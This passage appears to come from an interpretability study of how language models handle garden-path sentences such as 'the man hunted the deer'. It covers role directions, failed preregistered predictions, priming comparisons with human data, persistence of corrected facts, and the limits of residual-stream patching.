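These results count against the idea that one direction, the same for every noun, carries the object reading. They don't show that the role has no effect, since replacing the whole state removes most of the residue. Ding infers that the role is spread over more than one direction. One way this could happen follows from the account that Zhang and McCoy defend, in which a model stores a word and its role as a product of two vectors. If $f$ stands for the word and $r$ for the role, then changing "deer" from object to subject changes the state by

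$$h_{\text{subject}} - h_{\text{object}} = W\,\text{vec}\big( f_{\text{deer}}\,(r_{\text{subject}} - r_{\text{object}})^\top \big)$$

where vec writes the product out as one long vector and $W$ is a learned matrix. This change depends on $f_{\text{deer}}$, so "baby" would need a different one. An average over many nouns keeps only the part they share. That part may be enough for a probe to classify nearly every noun correctly, while an edit along it leaves the part specific to "deer" untouched.

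Products of this kind accounted for over 60% of the variation in the states of three language models at the full stop of simple sentences. It is unknown whether they also describe the state at an ambiguous noun. Fitting a separate role direction for each noun would test this directly.

Ding also tried a direction based on subject nouns that follow a comma. It left 0.31 to 0.74 of the residue and outperformed random directions in all seven models. But the direction also separates sentences with a comma from those without one, so its success could come from either difference.

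### Predictions that failed

Before collecting the data for each confirmatory experiment, Ding recorded the predictions and the planned analysis. Many held up, including those about the control with "they". These did not, or held in only some of the models:

| Prediction | Models in which it held |
|---|---|
| Object expectation predicts the residue on $S$ in the held-out sentences | 6 of 15 |
| The disambiguation error predicts it there too | 9 of 15 |
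| The same two relations hold for NP/S sentences | 1 of 5 and 0 of 4 |
| The error relation holds for MV/RR sentences | 6 of 9 |
| The object expectation relation holds for MV/RR sentences | 0 of 8 |
| Models write more objects after a garden path than after its comma version | 4 of 12 |
| Replacing "the deer" leaves at most half the residue, and less than replacing the main clause | 7 of 9 |
| A context about the man pursuing the deer makes an object more expected after "hunted" in over 70% of sentences | 0 of 11 |

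Van Gompel and colleagues compared garden path primes with comma primes in people, and the same comparison gave the opposite result in most Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the garden path sentence lowered the share of continuations with an object by 17.6 percentage points. This happened because models imitate the prime. Up to 29% of their continuations were garden path sentences without a comma, which count as having no object. Excluding these made the difference positive in all 12 models. The people in the original experiment spoke their completions, so this problem with punctuation didn't arise.

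The failed context experiment provides some evidence about the spike itself. It put a sentence such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" before the prime, and compared it with sentences in which the man and the deer do unrelated things. The expectation of an object after "hunted" rose by only 0.16 to 0.58 nats on average, but the garden path effect grew by 0.88 to 1.73 nats in all 11 models. Much of the context's effect must therefore occur when the model reaches the noun, presumably because "deer" fits what the man was pursuing. The main reason for caution is that Ding added this analysis after scoring the first two models.

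The four-way contrast has a similar weakness, since it was defined after the results of two models had been seen. The results on held-out sentences largely remove that concern for the residue on $L$, but less so for the relations on $S$, which were weaker on those sentences.

### Other traces of rejected information

The residue is distinct from comprehension errors. The models, like people, often wrongly answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", and the study compared how often they did so with the size of the residue across Christianson and colleagues' items. In the ten models that could answer the unambiguous control questions, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Both measures were reliable, so noise is unlikely to explain the low correlations. Locating the residue therefore doesn't by itself locate the source of the wrong answers.

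Rejected information doesn't always stay where the model first read it, either. Ding gave nine models statements with corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the old value still shifted later predictions towards itself, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with a context that mentioned Thursday for a different event. Ding then blocked attention to particular words to find where the answer got the old value. In six models, it came from positions after the original statement, including the correction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it came at least partly from the original statement directly. So the results for "the deer" may not hold for other kinds of revision.

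### Positions and depths, but not heads or neurons

Patching the residual stream at "the deer" replaces the combined output of every head and MLP block up to that layer, so it can't show which of them wrote the object reading there, or which heads at the later sentence retrieve it. Ding didn't patch single components. The finest division of depth was a quarter of the network, and it was used in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

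Every patch also replaces "the" and "deer" together, so the results can't distinguish the effects of the two positions. In Hanna and Mueller's circuit for Pythia-70m, some features already separated the two readings at "the". Patching one word at a time would show whether larger models do the same.

All the main patches also copy states in one direction, from the comma sentence into the garden path sentence. They show that most of the residue depends on the object states at "the deer". Patching those states into the comma sentence would test whether they are enough to create a residue there. The same run could record the surprisal of "ran" if the patch stops before the last layer.
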